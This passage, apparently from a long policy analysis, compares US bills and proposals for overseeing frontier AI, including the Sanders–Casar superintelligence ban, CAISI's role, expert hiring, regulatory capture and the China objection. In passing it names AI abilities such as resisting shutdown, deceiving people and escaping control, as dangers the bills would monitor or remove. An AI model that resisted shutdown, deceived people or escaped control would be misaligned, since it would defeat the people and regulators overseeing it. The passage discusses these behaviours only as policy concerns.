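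The department would monitor models at every stage, so it could deal with systems that a company never releases. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

Under the bill's definitions, the department might have to start by deciding which existing products are illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A lawyer could argue that this describes models already on sale. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people.

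The pause would also last until the department had organized itself and written its rules. Writing rules can take a long time even for an agency that already has offices and staff, such as CISA, which has not finished its reporting rule.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

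### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who could demand information | Who could stop a release | Who pays | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by a House committee | Nobody | Nobody | Taxpayers, $20 million a year | CAISI's director, for testing only |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | CAISI and certified assessors | Nobody | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for annual audits | Mostly the developer |
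| Great American AI Act | Draft; its frontier section became the FRONTIER Act | CAISI and the auditors | Not the auditors | Developers for audits; taxpayers for CAISI | Developer, auditor and CAISI, with room to blame one another |
| NSA-led testing | Voluntary, under the June order | Nobody | Nobody | The intelligence budget | NSA's director, mostly in secret |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Expired in January 2025 | Under secretary of commerce | The same under secretary | Taxpayers, $50 million authorized | The under secretary |
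| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed | New Commerce regulator and independent testers | The regulator | Taxpayers for the regulator; probably developers for testers | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testers inside companies | Commerce secretary | Taxpayers | Commerce secretary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled in September | New department | New department | Taxpayers | The department's head |

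### Hiring experts and keeping them independent

An agency can't judge AI models unless it can hire people who understand them, and AI companies can pay those people far more. Most of the proposals address this. The 2024 bill would have let the review office hire up to 50 people outside the normal rules on federal hiring and pay. The House bill allows CAISI only 15 such specialists, enough to staff one of the ten-person evaluations imagined above, and caps their pay at the vice president's salary.

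Britain's AI Security Institute is good evidence that a government can hire such experts. Low pay is probably not the only obstacle in Washington, since higher salaries would not have kept CAISI's last two directors if the White House forced them out.

The few people who can test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or may want to later. An agency that hires them could easily come to share those companies' views. Khan worries that companies could also gain influence by giving technical advice, because a body that keeps updating its own standards will keep asking for advice, and the regulated companies know the most. The House bill requires CAISI to consult developers before publishing any standard.

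The companies don't all want the same regulator, which makes capture a little harder. Eight days after OpenAI argued against a power to block releases, Anthropic proposed such a power, modeled on aviation safety. But both might welcome rules that kept smaller rivals out. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup would meet just as it reached the frontier. Congress could let the government pay for a company's first evaluation and publish the reasons for each decision, so that a startup could see whether officials were treating it worse than they treated OpenAI.

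### Rules that age

A fixed threshold can soon become a poor measure of danger. The 2024 bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The commerce secretary would have recommended changes at least every two years, but only Congress could have adopted them. The newer House bill handles this better because CAISI would define frontier systems by their abilities and update the definition when necessary.

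That flexibility is easier to accept in the House bill because CAISI would have no power over companies. An agency that could block a model shouldn't be able to change its rules overnight. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain their decision, which limits secret lobbying but takes time. Congress could write lasting duties, such as giving testers access and reporting escapes, into the law and let the agency update technical tests more quickly. A company could still appeal if a new test led to a ban.

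### Would reviews help China?

Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race and said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

This objection is weaker than it first appears against a review of public releases. During the 90 days in the 2024 bill, a developer would lose sales, perhaps to a Chinese competitor, but it could keep using its model to write software and help build the next one. A later release might also delay copying by foreign laboratories, which need access to a model to copy its abilities by questioning it. Chinese developers also face a government review before a public release.

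The objection is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act and the Sanders bill, because both could slow research inside a company. They would also do the most to catch a loss of control early, so Congress would have to accept some delay to get the full benefit. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a serious accident is and whether China would slow down too. Congress can't settle either question by changing how agencies are organized.

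### A new agency inside Commerce

A separate department would have the clearest responsibility, since AI would be its secretary's main job. But it would have to build everything at once, from payroll to secure laboratories, and in the meantime either models would keep improving or the entire industry would have to wait. CAISI already has testers and working relationships with the main developers, so starting there makes sense if Congress wants a regulator within a year or two.

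Leaving CAISI as it is would be a mistake, though, because its conflict of interest would remain. Congress could make it a separate bureau with a Senate-confirmed head, its own budget and a legal right to publish, and give the job of promoting the industry to someone else. The House bill allows but doesn't require the commerce secretary to study turning CAISI into a separate agency within the department.
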